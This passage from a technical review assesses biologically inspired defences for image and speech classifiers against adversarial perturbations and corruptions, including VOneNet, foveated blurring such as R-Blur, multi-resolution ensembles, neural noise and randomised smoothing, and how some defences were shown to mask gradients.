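The strongest evidence that biological detail matters comes from Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*. They trained two versions of VOneNet on Tiny ImageNet, both with a ResNet-18 back end. One drew its filter properties from measured distributions, and the other drew each property uniformly and independently from the same range. Removing the noise from both makes this a cleaner test of the filters than most.

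On corrupted pictures, the version with measured filter statistics was 7.85% more accurate than plain ResNet-18, in relative terms. Accuracy with the uniform bank was 8.72% lower than with the measured one, which implies that the uniform bank did slightly worse than having no special front end. The benefit therefore came from the particular mix of Gabor filters rather than from simply using them.

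Barbulescu and colleagues then looked for the reason. In both models, the next layer gave similar weights to filters with similar properties (a correlation of 0.75), but the two filter banks contained different filters. The uniform version had many small filters tuned to very fine detail, a combination almost absent in monkeys. These filters responded strongly and so had a large influence on the rest of the network.

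The measured bank may simply work as a better blur. The researchers reject this explanation because both banks contain similar numbers of filters for fine detail, but the number of filters matters less than how strongly they respond. In the measured bank, filters for finer detail responded more weakly, while in the uniform bank they did not. The measured bank therefore passes on less fine detail.

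Blurring still doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the measured bank did better on all 15 corruptions, including fog, where a low-pass filter usually does worse. Barbulescu and colleagues compared the measured statistics with only one alternative, a uniform draw, which is a poor design as well as an unbiological one. Researchers could test whether the biology matters by building a bank with the same balance of coarse and fine responses but with filter shapes and sizes unlike those in V1.

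The word "necessary" in the paper's title is too strong. On full-size ImageNet, Dapello and colleagues had found that using uniform filters lowered accuracy on corrupted pictures by only 1.1 points, or about 3% in relative terms, and caused no detectable loss under attack. The V1 filters' statistics may matter for corruptions, especially with small pictures, but neither study provides evidence that these statistics protect against an attacker.

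Other comparisons are more direct evidence against the idea that resembling V1 makes a classifier robust. VOneNet predicts real V1 responses about equally well with and without its noise, but its accuracy under white-box attack differs by 30.6 points between the two versions. Dapello and colleagues point this out and say the relationship between V1 similarity and robustness is far from resolved. In the 2025 retinal study, removing contrast normalisation or the brightness channel made the model's neurons much less like those in V1. The standard score for how well their properties match fell from 0.826 to 0.768 and 0.763 respectively, but robustness barely changed.

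The original correlation across 30 classifiers, like the one Shao and colleagues found for frequency bands, probably isn't causal. It was a good reason to build VOneNet, but the later experiments don't support using similarity to V1 as a measure of security.

### Normalisation and competition between neurons

Neurons in V1 also influence one another, but the original VOneNet doesn't model this. In one such interaction, divisive normalisation, the activity of surrounding neurons reduces each neuron's response, much as in the retinal block's final step. Cirincione and colleagues added a version of divisive normalisation to a classifier in 2022. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (Pogoncheff, Granley and Beyeler, 2023) reports that this improved accuracy on corrupted pictures and made some of the network's responses more like those in V1.

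Pogoncheff and colleagues tested that normalisation block and four other features of the visual system, adding each separately to the early layers of ResNet-50. One was a new form called tuned normalisation, in which the main influence on a channel comes from a distant group of channels:

$$x'_c = \frac{x_c}{1+\sum_k p_{c,k}\,x_k}.$$

Here $x_c$ is the response of channel $c$ at a given point in the image, and the weights $p_{c,k}$ follow a bell curve centred halfway round the list of channels. Training sets the width of the curve. Channels that respond at the same point can suppress each other, so a pattern that weakly activates all the channels has less effect.

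The researchers trained these networks on small ImageNet pictures, then retrained only the final layer for Tiny ImageNet. Tuned normalisation raised accuracy on corrupted pictures from 27.8% to 28.3%. No other feature did, including the divisive normalisation that had helped in the earlier work. Cortical magnification, which gives the centre of the picture more space, did the most to make the network resemble V1. It raised the overall V1 score from 0.550 to 0.587 but lowered clean accuracy from 61.3% to 54.8%.

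The two results on divisive normalisation don't necessarily conflict. Freezing the network kept the later layers from adapting to Tiny ImageNet, and the studies differ in where and how their networks normalise responses. But a half-point gain from the best of five features suggests that adding realistic circuits one at a time doesn't reliably improve robustness.

Baidya and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers with different simplified models of V1 and combined their answers, which improved accuracy across all categories of corruption. This might work because, in the ablations above, removing fine-detail filters helped against blur and noise, while keeping them helped in fog. Some of the improvement probably comes from combining models of any kind, because ensembles of ordinary networks also tend to be more accurate.

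LCANets, which Teti and colleagues introduced in 2022, make competition between neurons the main purpose of the front end. Each unit represents a small visual feature, and the units compete to explain the picture with as few active features as possible. The activity $a_i$ of a unit depends on its internal state $u_i$:

$$\tau\frac{du_i}{dt} = b_i - u_i - \sum_{j\ne i} G_{ij}a_j, \qquad a_i = \max(u_i-\lambda,\,0).$$

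The input $b_i$ measures how well the picture matches the unit's feature, $G_{ij}$ measures how much two features overlap, and $\tau$ sets the speed of the process. An active unit suppresses others that would represent the same part of the picture, and the threshold $\lambda$ sets weak responses to zero. Random noise rarely matches any feature well, so the process should remove much of it.

Teti and colleagues found that LCANets did better than standard networks on corrupted pictures, but were not very robust to attacks that used full knowledge of the competitive layer. An attacker can choose a perturbation that matches a feature or changes which feature wins. A later audio version, LCANets++, uses competition in several layers of a sound classifier. Its designers report that it better resists background noise and white-box FGSM. However, a front end that settles through many rounds of competition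 needs a much stronger test than FGSM.

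## Does sampling images as the eye does, with a sharp centre and several scales, help?

The human eye sees less than 1% of its visual field sharply at any moment. Cones, the cells that detect colour and fine detail, are densest in the fovea at the centre of the retina and become sparser away from it, so both resolution and colour fade with distance from the point of gaze. This uneven sampling is called foveation. People compensate by moving their eyes, so they usually recognise a scene from several fixations, each with a different part in focus.

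VOneNet and the simulated retina apply the same filters to the whole picture. A foveated front end blurs most of it, and the attacker's perturbation has to work for several fixations at once. However, suppose the fixation points are fixed and the back end is linear, with weights $v$. If $F_i$ is the filter for fixation $i$, averaging the scores from five fixations gives

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} v^\top F_i x = v^\top\Big(\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} F_i\Big)x,$$

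which is the score from a single combined filter. An attacker who knows where the system looks therefore faces an ordinary linear filter. Real networks are only roughly linear, so several fixations could still help more than this suggests.

### The first version was a crop

Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, simply cropped the picture and enlarged the crop to fill the network's input. They argued that networks learn to recognise objects at many sizes and positions, so cropping should do little harm. Networks aren't trained in this way on perturbations, so moving and resizing a perturbation should disrupt its match with the network's weights.

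In one study, researchers found the smallest perturbation that pushed the correct label out of a network's top five guesses, then cropped the perturbed pictures. AlexNet's top-five accuracy was 78.4% on clean pictures and 0.5% on perturbed ones. Cropping to the object raised it to 78.0%, but this relied on a box that a person had drawn around the object. Using three crops chosen by a model of visual attention raised it to 70.8%.

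These perturbations were easy to disrupt because they were only just large enough to work and didn't take the crop into account. When Luo and colleagues computed perturbations on the cropped object, accuracy fell to 1.8%. They suggested that the system could switch to another crop, which brought accuracy back to 76.8%. But an attacker who expects the switch can average the gradient over many possible crops, the method that later defeated random resizing.

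Another of their experiments suggests a problem for foveation in general. Restricting the perturbation to the object's bounding box lowered accuracy almost as much as perturbing the whole picture, while restricting it to the background left accuracy about 40 points higher. A system that centres its fovea on the object therefore keeps the most damaging part of the perturbation sharp.

### Sampling like the retina and the cortex

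Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, built two closer imitations of biological vision. Their retinal version samples the picture densely near the fixation point and sparsely far from it, then arranges the samples into a picture of the original size, which enlarges the centre. Their cortical version imitates the range of scales at which neurons in visual cortex respond. It takes square crops 40, 80, 160 and 240 pixels wide around the fixation point, shrinks the larger three to 40 by 40, and gives each crop to a separate branch of the network. The smallest crop keeps fine detail in a small area, while the largest covers most of the picture coarsely.

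Both versions sample the image at its centre and at four points towards the corners, then average the five sets of scores. The researchers also gave an ordinary network five plain crops to separate the effect of foveation from that of averaging. On clean ImageNet pictures, accuracy was 61.3% with plain crops, 62.9% with retinal sampling and 56.3% with cortical sampling.

Both versions improved accuracy under attack by 0 to about 30 percentage points at $L_\infty$ budgets up to 0.02 (about five brightness steps), but made little difference at larger budgets. Most of these tests used only ten ImageNet classes and five steps of PGD, although the improvement was about the same with 20 steps. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network did better than either version.

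Reddy and colleagues computed gradients through the sampling and checked for gradient masking in several ways. Very large perturbations reduced accuracy to zero, and ordinary PGD reduced accuracy more than attacks that used perturbations from another model, a stand-in gradient or only the model's decisions.

They also tried shrinking and enlarging the picture uniformly. This made the network slightly easier to attack, so lost resolution alone doesn't explain the benefit of retinal sampling. Uneven sampling seems to matter, perhaps because it trains the network to use larger features. In the cortical version, the coarsest branch alone gave part of the benefit, and combining several scales probably gave the rest.

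### How R-Blur works

Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, built a front end called R-Blur the year before their study of auditory features. It keeps every pixel in place but blurs the picture and drains its colour away from the fixation point, as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the picture, to imitate random variation in the eye's light-sensitive cells.
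2. Make one copy in colour and one in grey.
3. Measure the distance of each pixel $(x, y)$ from the fixation point $(x_f, y_f)$, relative to the width $W$ of the visual field:

$$e = \frac{\max(|x-x_f|,\,|y-y_f|)}{W}.$$

4. Use this distance to estimate the acuity of colour vision, $D_C$, which is highest at the fixation point, and of grey vision, $D_R$, which is lowest there. Group similar values together, so that the software needs only a few different blurs.
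5. Blur each copy by an amount that depends on its acuity $D$ at that pixel. The standard deviation of the blur is

$$\sigma = 0.05\,W\,(1-D).$$

6. Combine the blurred colour value $v_C$ and grey value $v_G$ at each pixel:

$$v = \frac{D_C\,v_C + D_R\,v_G}{D_C+D_R}.$$

In a picture 224 pixels wide, an acuity of 0.5 gives a blur of 5.6 pixels, and an acuity near zero gives about 11. Measuring distance in squares rather than circles makes it easier to cut out the region that needs each blur.

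During training, the software picks a random fixation point for each group of 32 pictures. At test time, a version of DeepGaze-III, a network that predicts where people will look, chooses five points in turn. After each choice, the software masks the surrounding area so that the next point falls elsewhere. The system then averages the classifier's scores for the five views.

### What R-Blur gains and what it costs

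Shah and Raj compared R-Blur with several alternatives using Auto-PGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that sets its own step size. The white-box column below averages results over several small perturbation budgets. The $L_\infty$ budgets are at most 0.008, or about two brightness steps.

| ImageNet accuracy (Shah and Raj) | Clean | Corruptions | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 70.3% | 33.6% | 0.1% |
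| Retinal sampling from Reddy and colleagues | 67.7% | 32.5% | 2.2% |
| VOneNet's simulated cortex | 68.7% | 35.8% | 11.9% |
| R-Blur | 60.5% | 39.0% | 17.2% |
| Adversarial training | 61.3% | 34.2% | 43.5% |

R-Blur resisted attacks better than the other biological front ends, but much less well than adversarial training. The two methods reduced accuracy on clean images by about the same amount. The adversarially trained model had an advantage because its training included perturbations as large as the largest $L_\infty$ ones in the test. R-Blur did best on corrupted pictures, beating adversarial training by 4.8 points here and by 7.1 points on Ecoset, a collection of pictures of everyday objects.

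Shah and Raj left Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur out of the corruption tests because R-Blur uses both. They kept other kinds of noise and blur, and R-Blur did especially well against noise, so its advantage may be smaller where noise is rare.

The retinal sampling result is much weaker than the original study suggested, and 2.2% is too low to rely on. Shah and Raj used the full set of classes, a stronger attack and a different way of choosing fixation points, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

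R-Blur's protection weakens quickly as the attack gets stronger. On ImageNet and the full Ecoset dataset, its accuracy was 35% to 44% under the smallest perturbations (an $L_\infty$ norm of 0.002 or an $L_2$ norm of 0.5). When the perturbations doubled in size, its accuracy fell to between 18% and 22%, while that of the ordinary networks fell to zero.

### Did the attack test the whole system?

Shah and Raj checked for gradient masking. They used one fixed sample of noise for every test picture so that randomness couldn't interfere with the attack. Running Auto-PGD for 50 steps instead of 25 raised its success rate by only 0.1 points. Averaging ten gradients at each step didn't strengthen the attack, and using a stand-in gradient for R-Blur weakened it.

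R-Blur was also tested with a certification method that needs no gradients. The method classifies 100,000 noisy copies of a picture and calculates, with at least 99.9% confidence, a distance within which no perturbation can change the most common answer. The certified accuracies at $L_2$ distances of about 0.5 and 1 were close to the measured accuracies under attack. This supports the claim that R-Blur increases the size of the perturbation needed to cause an error, although the certificate covers a vote over noisy copies, not the single prediction a normal system makes.

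The main weakness in the tests is that Shah and Raj chose the fixation points on the clean pictures and kept them fixed during and after the attack. A deployed system would have only the perturbed picture, and an attacker could try to shift the fixation points towards an uninformative corner. DeepGaze-III is a neural network, and the version here uses the R-Blur classifier to extract its features, so it may well be possible to fool both together. The published white-box accuracy is therefore an upper bound for a system that has to compute fixation points from the perturbed picture. Testing such a system would mean recomputing the fixation points after the attack, and ideally computing gradients through their selection.

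### Which parts of R-Blur matter?

Shah and Raj tested R-Blur with parts removed on a ten-class subset of Ecoset. Against perturbations with an $L_\infty$ norm of up to 0.008, the full version was about 45% accurate, while the ordinary network was close to zero. Adding noise during training contributed most to the improvement, so foveation accounts for less of it.

Blurring by distance from the sharp centre came next. Replacing it with a uniform blur, with a standard deviation of 10.5 pixels, improved robustness only slightly and reduced clean accuracy. But this is close to the strongest blur R-Blur uses anywhere, so a uniform blur chosen to give the same clean accuracy would better test whether a sharp centre helps. Losing colour towards the edges helped a little.

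Using five fixations also improved robustness significantly over using only the centre, and accuracy kept rising as the system used more of them. Each fixation requires its own pass through the classifier, so five take about five times as much computation as one, plus the computation needed to choose them. Adversarial training adds computation during training but needs only one pass at test time.

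The choice of fixation points may explain much of R-Blur's lower clean accuracy. When Shah and Raj tried 49 fixation points per picture and counted the picture as correctly classified if any of them gave the right answer, clean accuracy on ImageNet rose by 10 percentage points, to about the level of the ordinary network. But this method gives the model 49 chances and uses the correct label to choose among them. An ordinary classifier would probably improve too if it could try 49 crops, so the result doesn't show that a better gaze model could recover all 10 percentage points.

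### Many scales at once

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, claimed much more than any of these studies. Their defence copies a 32-by-32-pixel picture at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, enlarges the copies to the same size and stacks them, so the classifier receives 12 colour channels instead of three. Each copy also gets random noise, a shift of up to three pixels, and small changes to its contrast and colour. The shifts imitate microsaccades, which are tiny involuntary eye movements, and the different resolutions imitate seeing an object at different distances from the centre of gaze.

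The second part of the defence works inside the classifier. Fort and Lakshminarayanan noticed that a perturbation that fools a network's last layer often leaves its earlier layers responding to the original object. They trained a simple classifier on each of several layers and combined the results with a voting rule called CrossMax. If $Z_{l,c}$ is the score that layer $l$ gives class $c$, the rule computes

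$$A_{l,c} = Z_{l,c}-\max_{c'}Z_{l,c'}, \qquad B_{l,c} = A_{l,c}-\max_{l'}A_{l',c}.$$

The final score for each class is its third-highest value of $B$ across the layers, which is meant to stop one badly fooled layer from determining the result.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence using the version of AutoAttack designed for randomised models, with the standard $L_\infty$ perturbation limit of 8/255. None of the models they tested had adversarial training.

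| Accuracy under AutoAttack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions only | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| Several resolutions and voting between layers | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Three such models combined | 71.9% | 48.2% |
| Best model on the leaderboard at the time | 73.7% | 42.7% |

CIFAR-100 has small pictures like those in CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes. Adding light adversarial training raised the results for three combined models to 78.1% on CIFAR-10 and 51.3% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 test pictures, so sampling error alone is about four percentage points. The results would still have been remarkable if the attacks had been strong enough.

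### The defence was hiding its gradient

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the model with the released code and found severe gradient masking. They first changed the last layer of a model so that every picture had a misclassified neighbour within the perturbation budget, then ran the original attack on it. An adequate attack should always find such a neighbour, but the original attack succeeded only 60% of the time.

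Part of the problem was randomness, which made the loss change sharply from one run to the next. The other part was CrossMax, because different layers supply the third-highest score as the picture changes, so the gradient keeps switching between layers. An attacker can avoid this switching by building the perturbation on a version of the model that averages the layers, then using it on the real model. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had presented the switching as an advantage because it makes the gradient harder for an attacker to follow.

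Zhang and colleagues did this, averaged gradients over up to 100 random draws, and strengthened the attack with more steps and a different loss:

| Accuracy at 8/255 (Zhang and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the version that averages layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
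| The same, with further improvements | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Taking the better of this attack and a second adaptive one lowered the final figures slightly, to 10.9% and 13.6%, each an average of ten runs on 100 pictures.

The first version of this re-evaluation had a serious error of its own. It ran several attacks in a row and measured each one's size limit from the previous attack's output instead of the original image, so the perturbations could grow to ten times the permitted size. Fort found the mistake, and the figures above come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the adversarial images and checking them against the originals with a separate program.

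A small part of the robustness claim held up. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that ordinary networks had close to zero accuracy at 8/255, even when the outputs of ten were averaged. Reaching 11% to 14% without adversarial training is therefore a real improvement, but far too small to replace adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues didn't attack the combination of three models behind the 72% result because its code and weights weren't public, so that figure remains untested. But the combination uses the same voting rule and random inputs that made AutoAttack overestimate the single model's robustness.

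The original paper also reported that perturbations against its model often looked like the target class. An attack towards "cat" that started from a blank picture produced cat-like features. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took this as a sign of robustness. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that some perturbations were recognisable, but the model was still easy to fool, so recognisable perturbations are poor evidence of security. They consider the multi-resolution idea useful for other purposes, including generating images and building attacks that transfer to other models.

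### Letting the network choose where to look

Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, avoid the extra computation of repeated passes by building fixation into the network. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and repeatedly compares them with one another. Here, each block of the network combines information about every patch at three scales, then selects which patches to process and which to pass on unchanged. Successive blocks can select different patches, so the network can make several fixations in one pass. Learned weights determine both the scales and the selection, so this is a foveated network rather than a fixed front end.

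With a target of processing half the patches, the model did about 35% less computation than DeiT-S, a standard vision transformer. It was also slightly more accurate on clean images from 100 ImageNet classes (81.9% versus 80.9%). Akkaya and colleagues report an average improvement over DeiT of 27% across 12 attacks, but only 3% on common corruptions.

The 27% figure depends on how well the attacks handled the choice of patches. In normal use, each patch is either chosen or not, which hides the gradient as rounding does. Training uses a differentiable substitute for this choice, which an attacker could also use.

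## How much of the benefit comes from randomness in the front end?

Noise contributed more to R-Blur's robustness than foveation did, and VOneNet lost 30.6 points of accuracy under white-box attack without it. Both models include noise to imitate sensory cells, which respond a little differently each time the same picture appears. But anyone can add noise to a network without modelling an eye or an ear, so these gains may have little to do with biology.

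### Why neurons respond differently to the same picture

Carandini (2004), in *Amplification of Trial-to-Trial Response Variability by Neurons in Visual Cortex*, recorded from cells in primary visual cortex while repeatedly showing the same moving stripes. The variance of a cell's firing rate rose roughly in proportion to its mean. This also happens in a Poisson process, where spikes occur independently at some average rate and the variance of the spike count equals the mean.

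The mechanism that produces spikes adds very little noise. Carandini also measured the voltage inside the cells, which reflects the input they receive, and found that it varied much less than their firing. In one cell, the variance of the voltage grew less than fourfold across the range of responses, while the variance of the firing rate grew almost a hundredfold. A cell fires only when its voltage passes a threshold, and many stimuli barely raise it that far, so a small fluctuation can make the difference between no spikes and many. Even a model with the same voltage noise for every stimulus reproduced how the variance of firing grows with its mean.

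A front end uses a random number generator in place of neural fluctuations, which have several possible sources. *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels* lists unobserved changes in the state of the nervous system, chaotic activity in networks of neurons, and the random opening of ion channels. *Identification of interacting neural populations* adds small differences between repetitions of an experiment, such as exactly where the animal is looking, and notes that researchers often use "noise" for variation they can't yet explain.

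Noise in a simulated cortex is easier to justify biologically than noise earlier in the pathway, such as the noise that R-Blur adds to the picture or that Piper and colleagues added to their simulated retina in 2025. According to Carandini, the signals that reach visual cortex vary much less between showings of the same stimulus than the cortex's own responses do.

The strength of the noise relative to the response also depends on the time window the designer chooses for counting spikes, so biology alone doesn't determine it. In VOneNet, Dapello and colleagues scaled the responses to match the average in macaque recordings, 0.324 spikes in 25 milliseconds, and gave each unit noise with a variance equal to its response. At that average, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.57, which is larger than the response. If they had counted spikes over 100 milliseconds instead, the response would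 have been four times as large but the noise only twice as large.

### VOneNet with and without its noise

The middle row of this table comes from adding the published changes in accuracy to the scores of the full model.

| ImageNet accuracy | White-box | Corruptions | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.4% | 38.8% | 75.6% |
| VOneNet without noise | 20.5% | 41.5% | 74.3% |
| VOneNet | 51.1% | 40.0% | 71.7% |

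Without noise, the network with the simulated cortex is only four points more accurate than ResNet-50 under attack. Adding noise greatly raises accuracy under white-box attack but slightly lowers it on clean and corrupted images, so a designer who cares only about corruptions would do better to leave the noise out.

However, noise alone doesn't account for the full benefit. Dapello and colleagues added the same kind of noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 after its first block, scaled to the same firing rates. They scored each model by the average of its white-box and corruption accuracy. On this measure, the full front end gained 18 points over ResNet-50. Noise alone added less than half of that, and the front end without noise added about 3.4 points, so more than five points came from combining the two.

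They don't explain this interaction. One possibility is that ResNet-50 can learn first-layer filters whose responses stand out from the noise, while VOneNet's filters are fixed, so its later layers have to learn to tolerate the noise. Freezing ResNet-50's first layer before adding the noise would test this.

Yue and colleagues report a similar interaction for their gap-junction filter. Training with salt-and-pepper noise improved results with the filter, but not with JPEG compression or coarser pixel values. Their attack didn't account for the filter, so we can't tell from this result whether noise training and the filter work together against an attacker who knows the system.

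Dapello and colleagues also trained VOneNet with noise and then switched the noise off for both the attack and the test. The model kept more than half of its gain in robustness. With the noise off, the attacker gets the same gradient every time, so random gradients can't explain this part of the gain. Training with noise must have changed what the later layers learned. The linear account predicts something similar, because a classifier that has to give the right answer in noise needs a larger margin relative to its weights.

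The rest of the gain appears only with noise at test time, and some of it may come from the noise disrupting the attack. The comparison doesn't include a network with noise only at test time. Earlier defences that added randomness only at test time, such as randomly switching off neurons, did badly once attackers averaged their gradients over repeated runs.

Where the noise enters also seems to matter. Dapello and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on pictures with either altered textures or noise designed to confuse the network. It got 52.6% of corrupted pictures right, far more than VOneNet, but its white-box accuracy was 17.3%, barely better than an ordinary ResNet-50's.

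### Adding noise to a model of the ear

In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) tested whether noise also protects networks that recognise speech. Their front end splits sound into 211 frequency bands spaced as in human hearing, tracks each band's loudness over time, and compresses the result by raising it to the power 0.3. The output is a "cochleagram", which is similar to a spectrogram. The researchers added Gaussian noise of constant strength to the cochleagram and passed it to a ResNet-50, which had to identify which of 793 words occurred in the middle of a two-second clip.

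They attacked the waveform with 32 steps of PGD, computing gradients through the cochleagram and averaging them over eight draws of the noise at each step. The main $L_\infty$ budget was 0.001, for clips with a root-mean-square level of 0.1. The perturbation was therefore at least 40 dB quieter than the clip, much quieter than the attacks on Shah and Raj's recognisers.

As the researchers added more noise, accuracy under attack rose and then fell. It was highest when the noise was nearly as large as the average value in the cochleagram. With noise in both training and testing, the network was only slightly less accurate under this attack than an adversarially trained one, and it took 18 hours to train rather than 114. Under $L_2$ attacks, adversarial training did better. Noise in training alone also helped, as it had in VOneNet.

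All the networks had learned from speech mixed with background sounds, so this improvement came on top of ordinary noise training. Although the filters are modelled on the ear, the researchers chose the level of noise in the front end that gave the best accuracy under attack, not one measured in auditory neurons.

The attack grew stronger with more steps but not with averaging over more than eight draws, so the gradients were at least useful. But all the attacks relied on gradients, and each test used sets of only 100 clips. A gradient-free attack on the network with its noise switched off would be a valuable further check.

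### How noise can hide a perturbation

Dapello, Feather and colleagues explain the effect of test-time noise geometrically. When a network processes the same picture many times, its noisy responses form a cloud of points in a space with one dimension for each unit. A perturbed version of the picture produces a second cloud. If the two clouds overlap almost completely, the responses carry little information about which picture was shown, so later layers should treat both alike.

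For a simple case, give every unit independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let the perturbation shift the centre of the cloud by a distance $\Delta$. The best possible method of telling which cloud a response came from is then wrong with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}\right).$$

It is wrong 46% of the time for a shift of $0.2\sigma$, which is close to guessing, but only 2% of the time for a shift of $4\sigma$.

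Small shifts in many units add up. VOneNet's front end has about 1.6 million outputs, so moving each by 1/300 of the noise's standard deviation ($\sigma$) gives a total shift of more than $4\sigma$. This may be one reason VOneNet resists only very small perturbations.

The researchers measured the overlap by training a linear classifier to separate the clean cloud from the perturbed one. The classifier did poorly when the attack was weak and improved as the attack grew stronger and the network's own accuracy fell. They found this in VOneNet, in a smaller version for CIFAR-10 and in the speech network.

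The measured overlap is probably too high. For the two larger networks, the researchers first compressed the responses into 5,000 random combinations. If the noise is independent in each unit, this shrinks the shift relative to the noise by a factor of about 18 for VOneNet and 4 for the speech network. The later layers receive the full response, so they may detect differences that the linear classifier missed.

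Overlap also can't explain why a network stays more robust after its noise is switched off, because each picture then produces a single point instead of a cloud. For the speech network, the researchers measured, with the noise on and off, how easily a linear classifier could separate the sets of responses that different clips produced under small perturbations. With the noise off, the network trained with noise scored much like an adversarially trained one. With it on, the sets were much harder to separate, but perturbations added little to the difficulty the noise already caused. Random perturbations of the same size gave similar results. Noise therefore seems to help both by making the network learn sturdier features during training and by masking small perturbations at test time.

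The same account fits sound and images reasonably well. In both, the responses to clean and perturbed inputs overlap when the attack is weak. Stronger attacks spread out the responses to each class and make the responses to different classes more alike. These correlations don't prove that the overlap causes the robustness.

Stronger noise hides larger perturbations, but it also makes classes overlap. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell as the noise grew, while accuracy under attack was highest at an intermediate noise level. Designers can't work out the best amount of noise from the geometry alone, so they have to find it by experiment.

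### Taking a vote over noisy copies

Shah and Raj certified R-Blur with randomised smoothing, a method that has no biological component but comes with a mathematical guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classify each copy, and return the most common answer. For an ordinary classifier $f$, the smoothed classifier is

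$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

If the most common answer has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, no perturbation with an $L_2$ norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the result. All the other answers together have probability $1-p_A$, so $p_B$ can't be larger than that. As *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) explains, putting $1-p_A$ in place of $p_B$ gives a simpler and slightly more cautious radius:

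$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.326$, or about 1.16.

The proof uses the same overlap between clouds. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the worst possible classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to that movement. Even then, the probability of the original answer is still at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

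In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 cannot lower the probability from 99% to below 91%. A perturbation must be at least as long as the certified radius to lower the probability to 50%. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

The formula is the one Ford and colleagues used for errors in noise, with $\mu = 1-p_A$. A single classification typically has errors within the distance it gives, while the vote's answer is guaranteed not to change within that distance.

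*Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) calls computing $p_A$ exactly the main challenge, because it would mean running the classifier on every possible noisy copy. Instead, the software classifies a sample of copies and calculates a value that $p_A$ almost certainly exceeds. If 100 copies all get the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is above 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75 at $\sigma = 0.5$. If 100,000 copies all get the same answer, the radius rises to 1.9, but this takes a thousand times as much computation.

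The guarantee covers every attack within the radius, including attacks nobody has invented yet, so gradient masking is no longer a concern. But the answer it keeps unchanged may be wrong. The radius is also measured in the $L_2$ norm, and for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, a radius of 1.16 covers every $L_\infty$ perturbation only up to about three-quarters of a brightness step. Fog or a small rotation usually changes a picture by far more than that.

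VOneNet has no such certificate. It classifies each picture once, so there is no vote to certify, and its noise enters after the filters instead of at the pixels. A designer could take a vote and use constant Gaussian noise, which would give a certificate for changes in the filters' responses up to some radius $R$. If a pixel perturbation of length $r$ can change those responses by at most $Kr$, the certified radius for the picture is $R/K$. $K$ is easier to calculate when the filters are fixed than when training can change them.

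The harder problem is that VOneNet's noise depends on the response, so an attacker who changes the signal also changes the noise. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) show in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* that the standard certificate isn't valid when the amount of noise depends on the input. They prove a replacement, but it allows the noise level to change only very slowly between inputs, especially when the inputs have many dimensions.

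Gaussian noise on 150,528 pixel values has a length of about $388\sigma$, which varies by only about $0.7\sigma$ between draws. Raising $\sigma$ by 1% adds $3.9\sigma$ to the length. The two sets of noisy images then barely overlap, even though they have the same centre, so votes on one set give almost no information about votes on the other.

### Is biological noise better than plain noise?

Dapello, Feather and colleagues built a version of VOneNet whose noise had the same strength in every unit, regardless of the unit's response. It was only slightly less robust than the original, so they concluded that Poisson-like noise isn't necessary. The comparison probably favoured the original, because they set the standard deviation of the constant-strength noise equal to the average response. If that average was 0.324 spikes, as in the original model, this noise had only about a third as much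 variance as the original's Poisson-like noise.

Poisson-like noise may be easier to tune than plain noise. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose with the strength of Poisson-like noise and then levelled off, whereas too much plain noise lowered it again. Units with weak responses receive little Poisson-like noise, so increasing it does less damage to them. The advantage is modest, and using Poisson-like noise means giving up the standard certificate.

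In 2026, Preble and colleagues ran a properly matched comparison using noise with a different kind of structure, in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*. They recorded how an attack or a corruption changed the activity in one layer of a small network, and used these changes to shape the noise. "Full" noise copied the size of the changes in each unit and the correlations between units, while "per-unit" noise copied only the sizes. Plain noise had the same variance in every unit and no correlations between units. They scaled all three to the same average variance, froze the network up to the noisy layer, and retrained the rest on clean pictures of clothing.

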